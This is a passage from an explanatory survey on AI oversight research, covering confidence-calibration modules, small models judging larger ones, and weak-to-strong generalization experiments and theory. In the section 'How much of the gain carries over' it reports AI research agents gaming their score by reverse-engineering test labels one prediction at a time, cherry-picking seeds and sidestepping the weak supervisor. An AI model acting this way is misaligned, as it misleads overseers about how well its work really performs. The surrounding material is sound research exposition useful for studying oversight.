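Since both confidences lie between 0 and 1, the expression in brackets is never negative, and the loss keeps falling until confidence reaches 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the wrong ones. The loss therefore doesn't reward 70% confidence in answers that are right 70% of the time. In practice, Liu and colleagues start the correction at zero and stop training early, which limits how far the confidences move.

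LitCab reduced average expected calibration error (ECE) over eight tasks from 13.7% to 9.3%. More than half of that reduction came from one task, QAMPARI, where ECE fell from 29.0% to 9.6%. LitCab can also change which answers rank as most confident, which Liu and colleagues argue makes it more flexible than temperature scaling. But in the most confident half of the answers, the share that were correct was barely higher with LitCab (46.1%) than with temperature scaling (45.9%).

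*APRICOT*, from Ulmer and colleagues, trains a small language model, DeBERTaV3, to predict a confidence from the question and the large model's answer. It uses only text, so it works with closed models. A single answer is either right or wrong, so it doesn't provide a graded confidence to train on. Ulmer and colleagues therefore group similar questions automatically and use the large model's accuracy in each group as the target for every question in it. For GPT-3.5 on CoQA, this gave an ECE of 2%, compared with 13% when they trained on right-or-wrong labels.

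APRICOT was best at picking out wrong answers. For GPT-3.5's answers, APRICOT's AUROC was 0.72 on TriviaQA and 0.81 on CoQA, compared with 0.69 and 0.70 for the probabilities GPT-3.5 assigned to its own answers. APRICOT's ECE was sometimes higher than that of other methods. On TriviaQA it was 6%, compared with 1% for asking GPT-3.5 to state its confidence as a percentage.

A later comparison, in *Influences on LLM Calibration* (2025), found less consistent benefits from APRICOT. In one set of results, APRICOT reduced ECE from 45% to 11% when the prompt contained no examples, but AUROC worsened from 0.71 to 0.63. When the prompt included examples, both measures improved.

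### CORAL can also change the answer

CORAL, a method from Miao, Cho and Ungar, reads hidden states from a middle layer and adjusts the probabilities of the options in a multiple-choice question. The adjustment can be large enough to change which option is most probable.

The program runs the large model once per option, with the option's text after the question, and averages the hidden states over the option's tokens. A small network, with about five million weights for a model of width 4,096, then predicts a *residual* $r_j$ for each option $j$. If $p_j$ is the probability the large model gives the option, the target is

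$$r_j = y_j - p_j$$

where $y_j$ is 1 for the correct option and 0 for all the others.

The sum of the squared residuals is the *Brier score*, a standard measure that penalizes both wrong answers and misplaced confidence. The system adds the predicted residuals to the original probabilities, sets any negative results to zero and rescales the values to sum to 1.

Suppose the large model gives three options probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the network predicts residuals of −0.2, 0.25 and −0.05. The corrected probabilities are 0.3, 0.55 and 0.15, so the second option replaces the first as the most likely.

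A model's residuals are all zero only if it is always certain and always right. Miao and colleagues write that a perfectly calibrated model has residuals of zero, but when such a model is 70% confident, its residual is 0.3 seven times in ten and −0.7 three times in ten, so only the average is zero. The network can improve on a calibrated model only if the hidden states contain information about the answer that the probabilities don't reflect.

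The CORAL experiments used chat or instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and DeepSeek 7B. Each model had two networks, one trained on 10,000 questions from CommonsenseQA and RACE, a reading test, and the other on 8,400 MMLU questions. On new questions from the same sources, accuracy rose by 13 to 17 points on RACE, but only 1 to 3 points on MMLU and 0.3 to 1.7 on CommonsenseQA. Confidence improved most where accuracy gained little. Mistral's expected calibration error on MMLU fell from 18.5% to 3.3%, while on RACE it was already 3.2% and hardly changed.

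The transfer test applied the networks trained on CommonsenseQA and RACE to four benchmarks without retraining. The table shows the results averaged over the three models.

| New benchmark | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 60.1% | 70.6% | 6.5% | 4.4% |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 49.4% | 63.8% | 15.4% | 9.8% |
| HellaSwag (completing a passage) | 78.4% | 81.9% | 30.3% | 8.3% |
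| Math-MC (mathematics) | 47.2% | 49.1% | 12.8% | 4.3% |

Accuracy and ECE improved in all twelve combinations of model and benchmark, a far more consistent result than the fused calibration model's. Miao and colleagues report average accuracy gains of 10% on familiar benchmarks and 14% on new ones, but these are relative gains, equal to about 6 and 8 percentage points.

The large gains on RACE, ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA may also be partly due to how these tests are scored. Their standard templates compare the probabilities the model assigns to the text of each option, without listing the options together in the prompt. This can underestimate the model's ability, so CORAL may be recovering correct answers that the model would also have given with a better prompt. The gains were small on MMLU and CommonsenseQA, where the templates do list the options.

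Miao and colleagues did not compare CORAL with plain temperature scaling, so it is also unclear how much of the drop in ECE required a network. If the goal is only to correct confidence, a single direction in the hidden states may be enough. In *Calibration Across Layers*, Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025) found a direction that lowered ECE on MMLU without reducing accuracy.

Miao and colleagues report that CORAL took less than five hours to train on one older graphics processor and added about 0.3% to the time per question. But they tested it only on multiple-choice questions, where the system can score every possible answer, while open-ended questions have no fixed list of answers to score.

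### An 8B model that judges a 70B model

In the work most relevant to oversight, a small language model reads a larger model's answers and estimates the chance that each is right, without changing them. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained Qwen3 8B on the graded MMLU answers of eight models with between 3 and 72 billion weights. Qwen3 8B takes as input the question, the name of the model that answered and the full answer, and its probability of outputting "yes" is the estimate.

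The table compares these estimates with the answering models' own estimates, which Xiao and colleagues obtained by asking each model whether its answer was correct.

| Answering model | In the training data? | ECE: own estimate | ECE: Qwen3 8B | AUROC: own estimate | AUROC: Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | Yes | 20.0% | 2.5% | 0.58 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3 32B | No | 7.4% | 2.9% | 0.86 | 0.88 |
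| Phi-3-mini | No | 4.2% | 1.7% | 0.64 | 0.88 |

The small judge was better calibrated than all three models, including two it had never seen. It was much better than Llama 3 70B at picking out errors, but only slightly better than Qwen3 32B, a newer reasoning model that judged its own answers well. The third model, Phi-3-mini, is smaller than the judge, so its result provides little evidence about supervising a larger model.

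The judge's results look less impressive when measured by accuracy. It correctly classified 82.2% of Llama 3 70B's answers as right or wrong, but labeling every answer right would score about 78%, because the model answers about 78% of MMLU questions correctly.

TriviaQA, a new set of questions, was a harder test for the MMLU judge. Without retraining, its ECE was 10.5%, compared with 2.3% for a judge trained on TriviaQA. Both had an AUROC of 0.90, so the MMLU judge ranked answers by likely correctness equally well, but its confidence percentages were less accurate. Rescaling them with 5% of the TriviaQA data cut the ECE to 3.1%.

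Xiao and colleagues argue that a large model has no special insight into its own correctness, so another model can judge it instead. They trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to predict, from the question alone, whether Llama would answer correctly. Llama scored 77.6% and Qwen 78.2%, but always predicting success would also have scored about 78%, so this comparison is weak evidence. Their stronger evidence is that Qwen judged Llama's answers better than Llama did when both models could read them, probably because Qwen knows more of the material.

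It is less clear how much the ability to judge answers depends on a model's size. *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler, 2026) found that the reliability of models' confidence in their own answers stayed largely stable as the models got smaller and the subjects more specialized, even though accuracy fell. Those models were judging themselves, so the finding doesn't extend directly to a small model that judges a stronger one.

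### Spotting an error is easier than fixing it

A module can estimate confidence well without being able to answer the questions. Suppose a large model gets 90% of history questions and 40% of law questions right, and a module reports those percentages as its confidence for each subject. The module's ECE is zero. With equal numbers of history and law questions, its AUROC is 0.77, higher than APRICOT's for GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA. APRICOT works fairly well when given only the question, which suggests that it relies partly on this kind of pattern.

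Xiao and colleagues' judge was 7 points more accurate when it was shown the chosen option as well as the question, so it was also checking answers using its own knowledge. But a judge that can identify a doubtful answer can't necessarily identify a better one. If it correctly estimates that an answer to a four-option question has a 30% chance of being right, the other three options share the remaining 70%, or about 23% each on average. Unless the judge can tell which of them is more likely, switching lowers the chance of being right.

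Good results on confidence are therefore only weak evidence that a small model can control what a large one does. CORAL comes closest to showing such control because it does choose between answers, but its gains were small on MMLU, which depends heavily on knowledge.

A confidence estimate can still affect behavior indirectly, by determining when a system should withhold an answer, look something up or ask a person. Xiao and colleagues allowed at most 5% of the answers a system gave to be wrong. Under that limit, the system could answer 30% more of the questions when it used the small judge's estimates instead of Llama 3 70B's own.

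All the trained modules here learned from questions with known answers, and the judge needed more of these questions to correct its percentages on TriviaQA. People overseeing a model on work they can't check wouldn't have such answers. They would have to train a module on easier questions and hope it still worked on the harder ones.

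## Training a large model on a small model's labels

People can supply labels that are often right even without an answer key. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) studied how well a large model learns from such labels, using a small model instead of people to supply them.

A large model that learned a small model's labels perfectly would copy the mistakes along with the correct answers. Burns and colleagues hoped the large model would do better, because pretraining may already have taught it most of what the task requires. The labels would then only need to specify which task people want done. They call it *weak-to-strong generalization* when the large model outperforms the small model that taught it. Most later work on the question starts from their experiment.

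### The experiment and its score

For each task, the procedure has three steps:

1. A small model trains on half of a labelled dataset, using the true labels. This is the *weak supervisor*.
2. The weak supervisor labels the other half. A large pretrained model, the *strong student*, trains on these labels and never sees the true ones.
3. Another copy of the large model trains on true labels, to show how well the student could have done.

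The *performance gap recovered* (PGR) compares the three scores on new test data:

$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

The ceiling is the score of the copy trained on true labels. A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor, and 1 means the weak labels worked as well as true ones.

In a side experiment with image classifiers, for example, the weak supervisor, AlexNet, classified 56.6% of images correctly. One student reached 60.7% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 63.7% when trained on true labels, so it recovered 4.1 points of a 7.1-point gap, a PGR of 0.58. A better student reached 64.2% with AlexNet's labels and 74.9% with true labels. It improved on AlexNet by more, 7.6 points, but its PGR was only 0.42 because the gap was 18.3 points.

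### Language tasks, chess and reward models

The main experiments used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family. The largest took about ten million times as much compute to train as the smallest. The results differed sharply across three kinds of task.

The language tasks were 22 standard datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, all converted to yes-or-no questions. PGR was above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, and often above 0.5 for the largest students. It rose with the size of either model. This is encouraging for oversight, because the labels didn't become less useful as the student got further ahead of its supervisor.

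In chess, the models had to find the best next move in a puzzle. PGR was above 0.4 when the supervisor and student were close in size, but near zero with the smallest supervisors. For a given supervisor, it fell as the student grew. Some students with much weaker supervisors did worse than the same model with no extra training.

The third task, *reward modelling*, was to predict which of two chatbot responses a person would prefer. This task is the closest to real oversight because developers use such predictions to train assistants. It also had the worst results, with PGR usually about 0.1 and almost never above 0.2.

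Burns and colleagues also trained the student on true labels for easy examples only. People might be able to label easy examples even for a model whose hardest work they can't check. This training raised average accuracy on chess puzzles, but on the hardest ones the models did about as well as they had without training, or slightly worse.

Burns and colleagues give two reasons their setup may be easier than supervising a superhuman model. First, future models will have learned from human text to predict what people say, including their mistakes, so they may easily copy a human supervisor's errors. The students in the experiment had no similar practice at imitating small models. Second, pretraining text contains people's answers to questions much like the test questions, but no superhuman answers. The image experiment partly addresses this second concern, because its students had learned from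 images without any labels and still recovered 42% and 58% of the gap.

### Letting the student disagree

The students copied some of their supervisors' errors. They agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. When the supervisor was much weaker, the student's accuracy often peaked early and then fell as it learned the supervisor's mistakes, sometimes during the first pass through the training data. Stopping at the peak would have raised PGR by about 15 percentage points on language tasks and 5 on reward modelling, but finding the peak requires true labels. Larger students copied fewer of the errors, although they have more capacity to fit them.

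The *auxiliary confidence loss* counteracts copying by mixing the student's own opinion into the label it trains on. Let $f(x)$ be the probability the student gives to "yes" and $f_w(x)$ the probability in the weak label. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{CE}\big(f(x),\ (1-\alpha)\,f_w(x) + \alpha\,\hat f(x)\big)$$

CE is cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. It is lowest when the student's probability matches the target, which is a weighted average of the weak label and $\hat f(x)$, the student's current prediction rounded to 0 or 1.

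Suppose the weak label gives "yes" a probability of 70% and the student gives it 20%. Ordinary training pulls the student up towards 70%. With $\alpha = 0.75$, the value Burns and colleagues used for their largest students, the target is $0.25 \times 0.7 + 0.75 \times 0 = 0.175$, so training pushes the student slightly further from the label. Even a weak label of 100% would raise the target only to 25%. The labels have the most influence early on, because $\alpha$ starts at zero and rises to its full value over the first fifth of training.

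A student could satisfy the second part of the target by answering "yes" to everything. To prevent this, the program sets the rounding threshold so that half of the examples in each batch round up to 1. This works for yes-or-no questions with a known balance of answers, but it doesn't extend to open-ended text.

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. It slightly lowered PGR for smaller students, and on some datasets it had no effect or made results worse. These mixed results are to be expected, because the loss reinforces the student's own predictions and so helps only if they are mostly right. The large gain is fairly trustworthy because Burns and colleagues held out GPT-4 and about half the datasets while developing the method.

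Chess and reward modelling needed different methods. In chess, it helped to train in stages, with the small model teaching a slightly larger one, which then taught a still larger one. This helped little on language tasks and not at all on reward modelling. For reward modelling, Burns and colleagues first trained the student to predict the text of ChatGPT conversations, ignoring the human ratings, and PGR rose by 10 to 20 percentage points. Stronger weight decay, added label noise and several other standard techniques did not consistently help.

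The research group EleutherAI repeated the language experiment with open models, using Qwen1.5 0.5B to supervise Llama 3 8B. On four of the 25 datasets, every model scored almost perfectly, which left almost no gap to recover. PGR was above zero on all the other 21, so the basic effect doesn't depend on OpenAI's models.

EleutherAI tried several ways to improve on plain training, but none helped consistently. It had the trained student relabel the data for a fresh copy of itself, tested two other loss functions, and used simple classifiers on the student's hidden states to remove or replace doubtful labels.

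The confidence loss beat plain training on 16 of the 21 datasets. Chance alone would produce at least 16 wins only about 1% of the time, but two tests that account for the size of each difference gave p-values of 0.135 and 0.079. The confidence loss therefore tended to fall behind by more on the other five datasets than it gained on the 16. EleutherAI notes that Burns and colleagues also saw little effect at this scale, so the result doesn't contradict the large gain with GPT-4.

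EleutherAI suggests that plain training may already bring out nearly everything the large model knows about these tasks. That may be true of these datasets, but later experiments on other tasks found much more room for improvement.

### Choosing which labels to trust

One can train the student only on labels that are likely to be right, without changing the loss. Burns and colleagues tried keeping the labels the small model was most confident in, but this helped only when the labels were very poor, around 60% accurate on yes-or-no questions.

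Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, use the small model's hidden states instead. They train a small network to predict whether the small model's answer is right from its last-layer hidden state at the answer's final token. This network is like the confidence modules that correct a large model's stated confidence, but its input comes from the small model, which is the supervisor. They trained it on MMLU questions with known answers, then used it to choose labels on five other multiple-choice tests. When the supervisor was Qwen3 0.6B, it answered only 53% of the test questions correctly, but 98% of the labels the network kept were correct.

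The table gives average accuracy on the five tests for two pairs of models.

| | OLMo 2 1B → 13B | Qwen3 0.6B → 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 43.1 | 52.6 |
| Large model before training | 73.8 | 79.4 |
| Trained on randomly chosen weak labels | 74.7 | 86.0 |
| Trained on the small model's most confident labels | 75.1 | 85.7 |
| Trained on labels the network chose | 80.9 | 87.1 |
| Trained on true labels | 81.2 | 87.0 |

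The network made a big difference for OLMo but a small one for Qwen, where random labels already worked well. Across eight pairs, its labels were statistically as good as true labels in five, better in one and worse in two.

The OLMo column also shows a weakness of PGR, which doesn't account for how good the large model was before training. The 13B student would score 0.81 without any training, because it was already far ahead of its supervisor, so its PGR of 0.83 with randomly chosen labels mostly reflects its starting ability. Uzunoğlu and colleagues instead measure progress from the untrained student. On that scale, the random labels achieved 12% of the possible improvement and the network's choices achieved 96%.

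The gains were smaller in mathematics. Uzunoğlu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3 8B on answers from Qwen3 1.7B. Accuracy rose from 18.9% to 26.0% with unfiltered answers, 26.6% with filtered answers and 27.4% with the true answers. The network also worked less well when the task format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. An overseer would therefore need some tasks with known answers in the same format as the tasks without known answers.

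Labels can also become unreliable under a *distribution shift*, when the supervisor labels data unlike its training data, such as text from a different source. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) found in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* that a student given plain weak-to-strong training under these shifts often performs worse than its supervisors. In that case, a developer would do better to use the small model directly.

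The proposed remedy, RAVEN, uses several weak supervisors and learns how much weight to give each one while training the student. Suppose three supervisors give "yes" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2. Their plain average is 0.63, but if RAVEN has learned weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the label becomes 0.39, which changes the answer to "no". In experiments on images, text classification and human preferences, RAVEN beat the alternatives by over 30% on shifted data and matched or beat them on ordinary data. It gave more weight to the more accurate supervisors. However, reweighting can't help when all the supervisors make the same mistake.

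### Methods found by AI agents

Reward modelling had the lowest PGR in the 2023 experiments, and Anthropic took up a similar task in April 2026. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents search for better methods of training a student, Qwen3-4B-Base, with a weaker supervisor, Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat. The student had to predict which of two chat responses people preferred, and the test data came from the training sources and two other collections.

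Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four earlier methods, including training on all the weak labels and training on only the confident ones. The best of these reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, which cost about $18,000. Each began with a different vague suggestion, such as reweighting the data, and they shared their findings and code with each other. Their best method reached a PGR of 0.97.

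Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods, with scores from 0.62 to 0.93, but the one that scored 0.97 is not among them. A method called *EM posterior*, which scored 0.78, is the most useful to follow in detail because they later tried it on a much larger model. It treats the true preference for each pair of responses as unknown and estimates it from the small model's label and the large model's own opinion:

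1. The untrained large model compares the two responses, A and B, under several prompts and in both orders. Each time, the program records the log-probability of the answer "A" minus that of "B". The average of these margins gives a first estimate of the chance that A is better. Their spread shows how stable the large model's opinion is.
2. The program estimates two rates for each pair: how often the small model would choose A if A were better, and how often it would choose A if B were better. The rates depend on the small model's confidence, on the large model's margins and on whether the two models agree. Without true labels to count errors against, the program picks the rates that make the small model's actual labels most probable.
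3. Bayes' rule combines the first estimate with the small model's label. The program then softens the estimates that are still uncertain and sharpens the confident ones.
4. The large model trains on the results. Its new predictions help to re-estimate the small model's error rates, which gives better labels for a second round of training.

Suppose the large model gives A a 30% chance of being better, and the small model chooses A. If the small model chooses A in 70% of such cases when A is better and 40% when B is better, the new estimate is

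$$\frac{0.3\times0.7}{0.3\times0.7+0.7\times0.4}\approx 43\%$$

so B remains the favourite and the small model's label loses. With rates of 90% and 10%, the estimate would be 79% and the label would win. The method can overrule a weak label only if the large model's first opinion contains some information, and it can't detect a mistake that both models make.

The method that scored 0.93 relies even more on the large model. It searches the large model's hidden states for a direction that gives consistent answers when the two responses swap places. This search uses no labels, so it can't determine which end of the direction means "better". The program chooses the end that agrees with most of the small model's labels. The student's first round of training also uses these labels, mostly on examples where they agree with the direction, but much of what the student learns comes from its own hidden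 states.

Another method trains the large model for two passes on the half of the data where the small model is most confident, then for three passes on all the data at half the learning rate. It scored 0.68, three times the score of the best method the researchers had tuned by hand, although one of their methods also trained on confident labels.

### How much of the gain carries over

Some of the improvement on the chat task came from how the agents searched. They could get a PGR score for their predictions as often as they liked, and they used these scores to guide their search, so the test set was no longer an independent check on the result. Some agents tried many random seeds and built on whichever scored best. Others worked out individual test labels by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. In mathematics, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem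 was usually right, so it didn't need the supervisor. In coding, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the team detected and disqualified such entries, but a search with unlimited scoring can still favour methods that happen to suit one test set.

Trying the methods on new tasks is therefore a better test. Wen and colleagues applied the two best methods to judging mathematics answers and computer programs, changing their settings but not their steps. The top method had a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, where the best hand-tuned result was about half as high. The second method had a PGR of 0.75 in mathematics but lowered performance in coding. This method depends heavily on the large model's predictions before training, which were much less accurate for code than for mathematics.

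EM posterior was less successful on a larger model. Wen and colleagues used it to train Claude Sonnet 4 on preferences about helpfulness, with Anthropic's production training system, and the score improved by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. They argue that the large model's initial margins between responses were too weak to correct the labels. They suspect that restricting the model to a single-token answer, "A" or "B", failed to draw out its knowledge. Letting it reason first, or comparing the probabilities it assigns to whole responses, might have produced more informative margins.

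They also say that the agents' methods tend to exploit features of the particular models and data used to develop them. In each new setting, EM posterior works only if the large model's initial predictions are informative. Anthropic's summary calls the method it tried on Sonnet 4 the agents' most effective, but the technical account identifies that method as EM posterior, which had a PGR of 0.78. The method that reached 0.97 may do better or worse at Sonnet 4's scale.

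Methods that agents find can work on larger models. In a later project that did not use a small model's labels, Anthropic found that training methods agents had developed against problems such as deception still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than those the agents had used.

### Learning to reason from a weaker model

A label can also be a whole written solution. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, fine-tuned large models on *reasoning traces*, the step-by-step working that a smaller model writes before its answer. The smaller models had already learned to reason through reinforcement learning. If a larger model could learn to reason from these traces, developers could avoid running that expensive training on it.

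The main student was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which solved 60.2% of MATH-500 problems before training. Reinforcement learning raised this to 80.2%. The table shows how the student did after fine-tuning on traces from two smaller models.

| | 0.5B supervisor | 1.5B supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor alone | 32.2 | 59.0 |
| Student trained on all traces | 52.0 | 71.2 |
| Student trained on traces with right answers | 69.2 | 79.0 |
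| Student trained on traces with wrong answers | – | 70.2 |

Yuan and colleagues report that weak supervision recovers close to 94% of the gain from reinforcement learning. They calculate this figure for this student using the 1.5B supervisor's correct traces and the PGR formula, with the student trained by reinforcement learning as the ceiling: $(79.0-59.0)/(80.2-59.0) = 0.94$. This training was also about 25 times as fast as reinforcement learning. With a 14B student and the same supervisor, the average over five tests was 71%.

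Keeping only the correct traces requires an answer key, which reinforcement learning also uses. The 94% result is therefore good evidence that weak traces can save computation, but it doesn't apply to tasks where nobody knows the answers. When trained on all the traces, which requires no answer key, the 7B student recovered 58% of the gap.

Traces with wrong answers improved the student almost as much as the unfiltered mixture did. The training seems mainly to have changed how the student worked, for example by making it write out more steps, which let it use mathematics it had already learned. The supervisor's size mattered less than whether it had learned to reason this way. Traces from a 32B model without reasoning training raised the student's score only to 67.2%, compared with 71.2% for traces from the 1.5B model.

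A supervisor can still be too weak to help. Training on all the traces from the 0.5B model lowered the student's score from 60.2% to 52.0%. By Yuan and colleagues' measure, this student still recovered 41% of the gap, because the measure uses the supervisor's score of 32.2% as its baseline rather than the student's score before training.

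## How far the student can surpass its supervisor, and what it inherits

Students often outperform their supervisors because they can't easily reproduce mistakes that don't fit their own representations. Suppose a small model labels film reviews as positive or negative and makes some errors because of quirks in its hidden states. If the large model has a clear direction for sentiment and nothing that corresponds to those quirks, it learns to label by sentiment, because sentiment explains most of the labels and the errors look like noise. But if the small model calls every long review positive, the large model can learn that rule too, because it also represents length.

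The two models may also answer different questions correctly. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) gives the example of a student with 60% accuracy that reaches 75% after learning from a supervisor with 70%. If both models are right on the same 45% of questions, at least one is right on 85%, which leaves room for this gain. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) cites that paper as evidence that the student's gain depends on how well the two models complement each other as well as on the supervisor's accuracy.

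A student can also gain by fitting its data less closely. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove for simple regression models that a student can compensate for a supervisor that fit the noise in its own training data. They also analyze a student that learns easy features of the task from its supervisor and relies on its own broader pretraining for the hard ones.

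### A guarantee from geometry

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, turned the first of these ideas into a theorem. It covers tasks where the answer is a number. Let $t$ be the true answers, $w$ the supervisor's predictions and $s$ the student's predictions after training on $w$. If $d(a,b)$ is the average squared difference between two sets of predictions, then

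$$d(s,t) \;\le\; d(w,t) - d(s,w)$$

The student's error is at most the supervisor's error minus the disagreement between the two. If the supervisor's error is 0.20 and the disagreement is 0.05, the student's error is at most 0.15.

The theorem holds for any supervisor, but the student must meet three conditions. The functions it can learn must form a *convex* set, meaning that any weighted average of two of them is also in the set. This is true if training changes only the last linear layer. The set must also contain the true function, and training must find the function in the set closest to the supervisor's.

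The proof treats each function as a point in space, with $d$ as the squared distance. Training picks $s$, the point in the set nearest to $w$. Since the set is convex, the line from $s$ to $t$ stays inside it. A small step along that line can't bring the student closer to $w$, because $s$ is already the nearest point. The angle at $s$ between the directions to $w$ and $t$ must therefore be at least 90°. At exactly 90°, Pythagoras' theorem gives $d(w,t) = d(w,s) + d(s,t)$, and a wider angle makes $d(w,t)$ larger. Rearranging gives the inequality.

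In simulations, the student's gain almost exactly equaled the disagreement. Charikar and colleagues also tried real molecular-property data, with a 12-layer Transformer as the student and two-layer ones as supervisors, and the gain roughly followed the disagreement. On one dataset, the student's average error exceeded the theorem's limit for all eight supervisors, by 0.04 to 0.17 on errors of about 1.1 to 1.2. The theorem's assumptions held only approximately, but the supervisor with the lowest limit still produced the best student. Calculating that limit requires the supervisor's true error, so an overseer without true labels can't use it to choose a supervisor.

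### When the assumptions fail

The student can do worse than its supervisor if its representation can't express the true function. For a student that learns linear functions, Li and Cai split the supervisor's error into a part the student can represent and a part it can't. The student inherits all of the first part and none of the second. Suppose the supervisor's error is 0.20, split into 0.15 and 0.05. If the student can express the true function, its error is 0.15. If the best it could do with true labels is an error of 0.08, its total error is 0.15 + 0.08 = 0.23, which is higher than the supervisor's.

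Accuracy is a poor guide to choosing a supervisor. Li and Cai construct two cases in which the supervisors have the same average error, 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The cases differ only in whether the supervisors' largest errors lie in a direction the student can represent.

Without convexity, the student function nearest the supervisor's may be further from the truth than the supervisor's is. Suppose the supervisor predicts 0, the true answer is 1, and the student can predict only 1 or −0.9. The student picks −0.9, which is nearer to 0, and its squared error is 3.61 instead of the supervisor's 1. The set of functions a neural network can reach when all its weights are fine-tuned generally isn't convex, so the theorem doesn't cover the usual way of training large models. It also doesn't cover classification, which includes the yes-or-no tasks that Burns and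 colleagues used. Charikar and colleagues report that their result still seems to hold roughly in some experiments without convexity.

A student that disagrees with its supervisor hasn't necessarily improved on it. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the two models, so that the one with the better representation supervised the other, the disagreement matched the accuracy that the student lost. The larger model doesn't always have the better representation. In simulations with little pretraining data, the simpler network did.

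No amount of unlabelled data can establish whether a student has improved. Li and Cai prove this with two situations in which every supervisor and student prediction is the same in both, and only the truth differs. Training on the first supervisor's labels raises the error from 3.25 to 4.25 in one situation and lowers it from 11.25 to 8.25 in the other. Telling them apart requires some true labels, but the number needed to choose between supervisors depends mainly on the number of supervisors, not on the width of the student's representation.

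### Training shrinks the disagreement

Language models usually train on probabilities, not squared differences. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, derive bounds for classification with KL divergence as the measure of error. Let $D_w$ and $D_s$ be the average KL divergences from the true answers to the supervisor's and student's predictions, and let $d$ now be the KL divergence from the supervisor's predictions to the student's. Then

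$$|D_s - D_w| \;\le\; C\sqrt{d}$$

where $C$ is a positive constant. A student close to its supervisor can't be much worse, but it can't be much better either. Cutting $d$ to a quarter halves the largest possible gain. The difficulty is that $d$ is exactly what training minimizes, so a student that trained perfectly on the weak labels would gain nothing.

This is consistent with Charikar and colleagues' guarantee, which depends on how much the student still disagrees with the labels after fitting them as well as its representation allows. Some disagreement usually remains if only the last layer can change. A large model that can change all its weights may be able to fit nearly every label, including the mistakes. Something else, such as early stopping or Burns and colleagues' confidence loss, then has to preserve the disagreement.

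The second bound concerns confidence calibration. Yao and colleagues use *marginal calibration error* (MCE), which adds up the gaps between probability and accuracy for every class. With two classes, it is twice the expected calibration error (ECE). They prove that

$$|\mathrm{MCE}_s - \mathrm{MCE}_w| \;\le\; 2\sqrt{1-e^{-d}}$$

For $d = 0.01$, the right-hand side is about 0.20, so in a two-class task the two ECEs differ by at most about 0.10. This limit is loose. The smallest supervisors in the experiments had ECEs of 0.042 and 0.049, so a student at this distance could have an ECE anywhere from zero to about 0.15. At $d = 0.001$, the limit falls to about 0.03. A student that closely copies an overconfident supervisor will be overconfident too, but the bound is too loose to be informative about students farther from their supervisors.

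### More training, worse answers

Yao and colleagues tested these ideas on CAI-Harmless, a dataset of paired responses in which one is less harmful than the other. They used 4,000 pairs to train the supervisors, another 4,000 for the supervisors to label and 4,000 for testing. They used models from the GPT-2 family and Pythia models with 70 million to one billion weights.

More capable supervisors produced more accurate students, as the first bound suggests. Larger students tended to have higher ECEs. As the supervisor grew, the student's ECE first fell and then rose. Yao and colleagues suggest a trade-off between the supervisor's calibration and the student's disagreement with it. A small supervisor may be well calibrated, but a much larger student won't follow it closely, while a larger supervisor is easier to follow but may pass on worse calibration. The bounds are consistent with this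 pattern but don't imply it, so the explanation remains tentative.

As students trained for longer on labels from the smallest supervisors, they became more like those supervisors. Their accuracy fell, but their confidence became better calibrated, as shown by a lower ECE. GPT-2 XL, which is more than ten times the size of GPT-2 Base, eventually fell below GPT-2 Base's accuracy of 90.95%. This is consistent with the first bound, which allows a student to be somewhat worse than its supervisor as well as better.

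### What pretraining contributes

A network with random weights has the same capacity as a pretrained one of the same design, so size alone doesn't make a good student. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a task whose answer depends on a single direction in high-dimensional data. A random starting direction is almost perpendicular to the right one. If the task is hard enough, a student that starts there learns almost nothing from a number of examples proportional to the number of dimensions, even when the labels are true.

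In this model, pretraining finds the direction along which the unlabelled data vary most. If that direction is close enough to the right one, training on weak labels moves the student closer, until the supervisor's systematic errors prevent further progress. The proof guarantees this only when the starting angle between the two directions is below a limit, which ranges from 0.6° to 6.1° depending on the network's activation function. In simulations, it worked from angles of up to about 50°.

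Yao and colleagues then tested checkpoints saved during pretraining, 154 from Pythia-6.9B and 317 from OLMo-7B. Models from the same families with one billion weights supervised them on judging which responses were more helpful or harmless. Pythia-6.9B failed to beat its supervisor at roughly the first 15 checkpoints, then improved steadily and later levelled off with some fluctuation. OLMo-7B followed a similar course.

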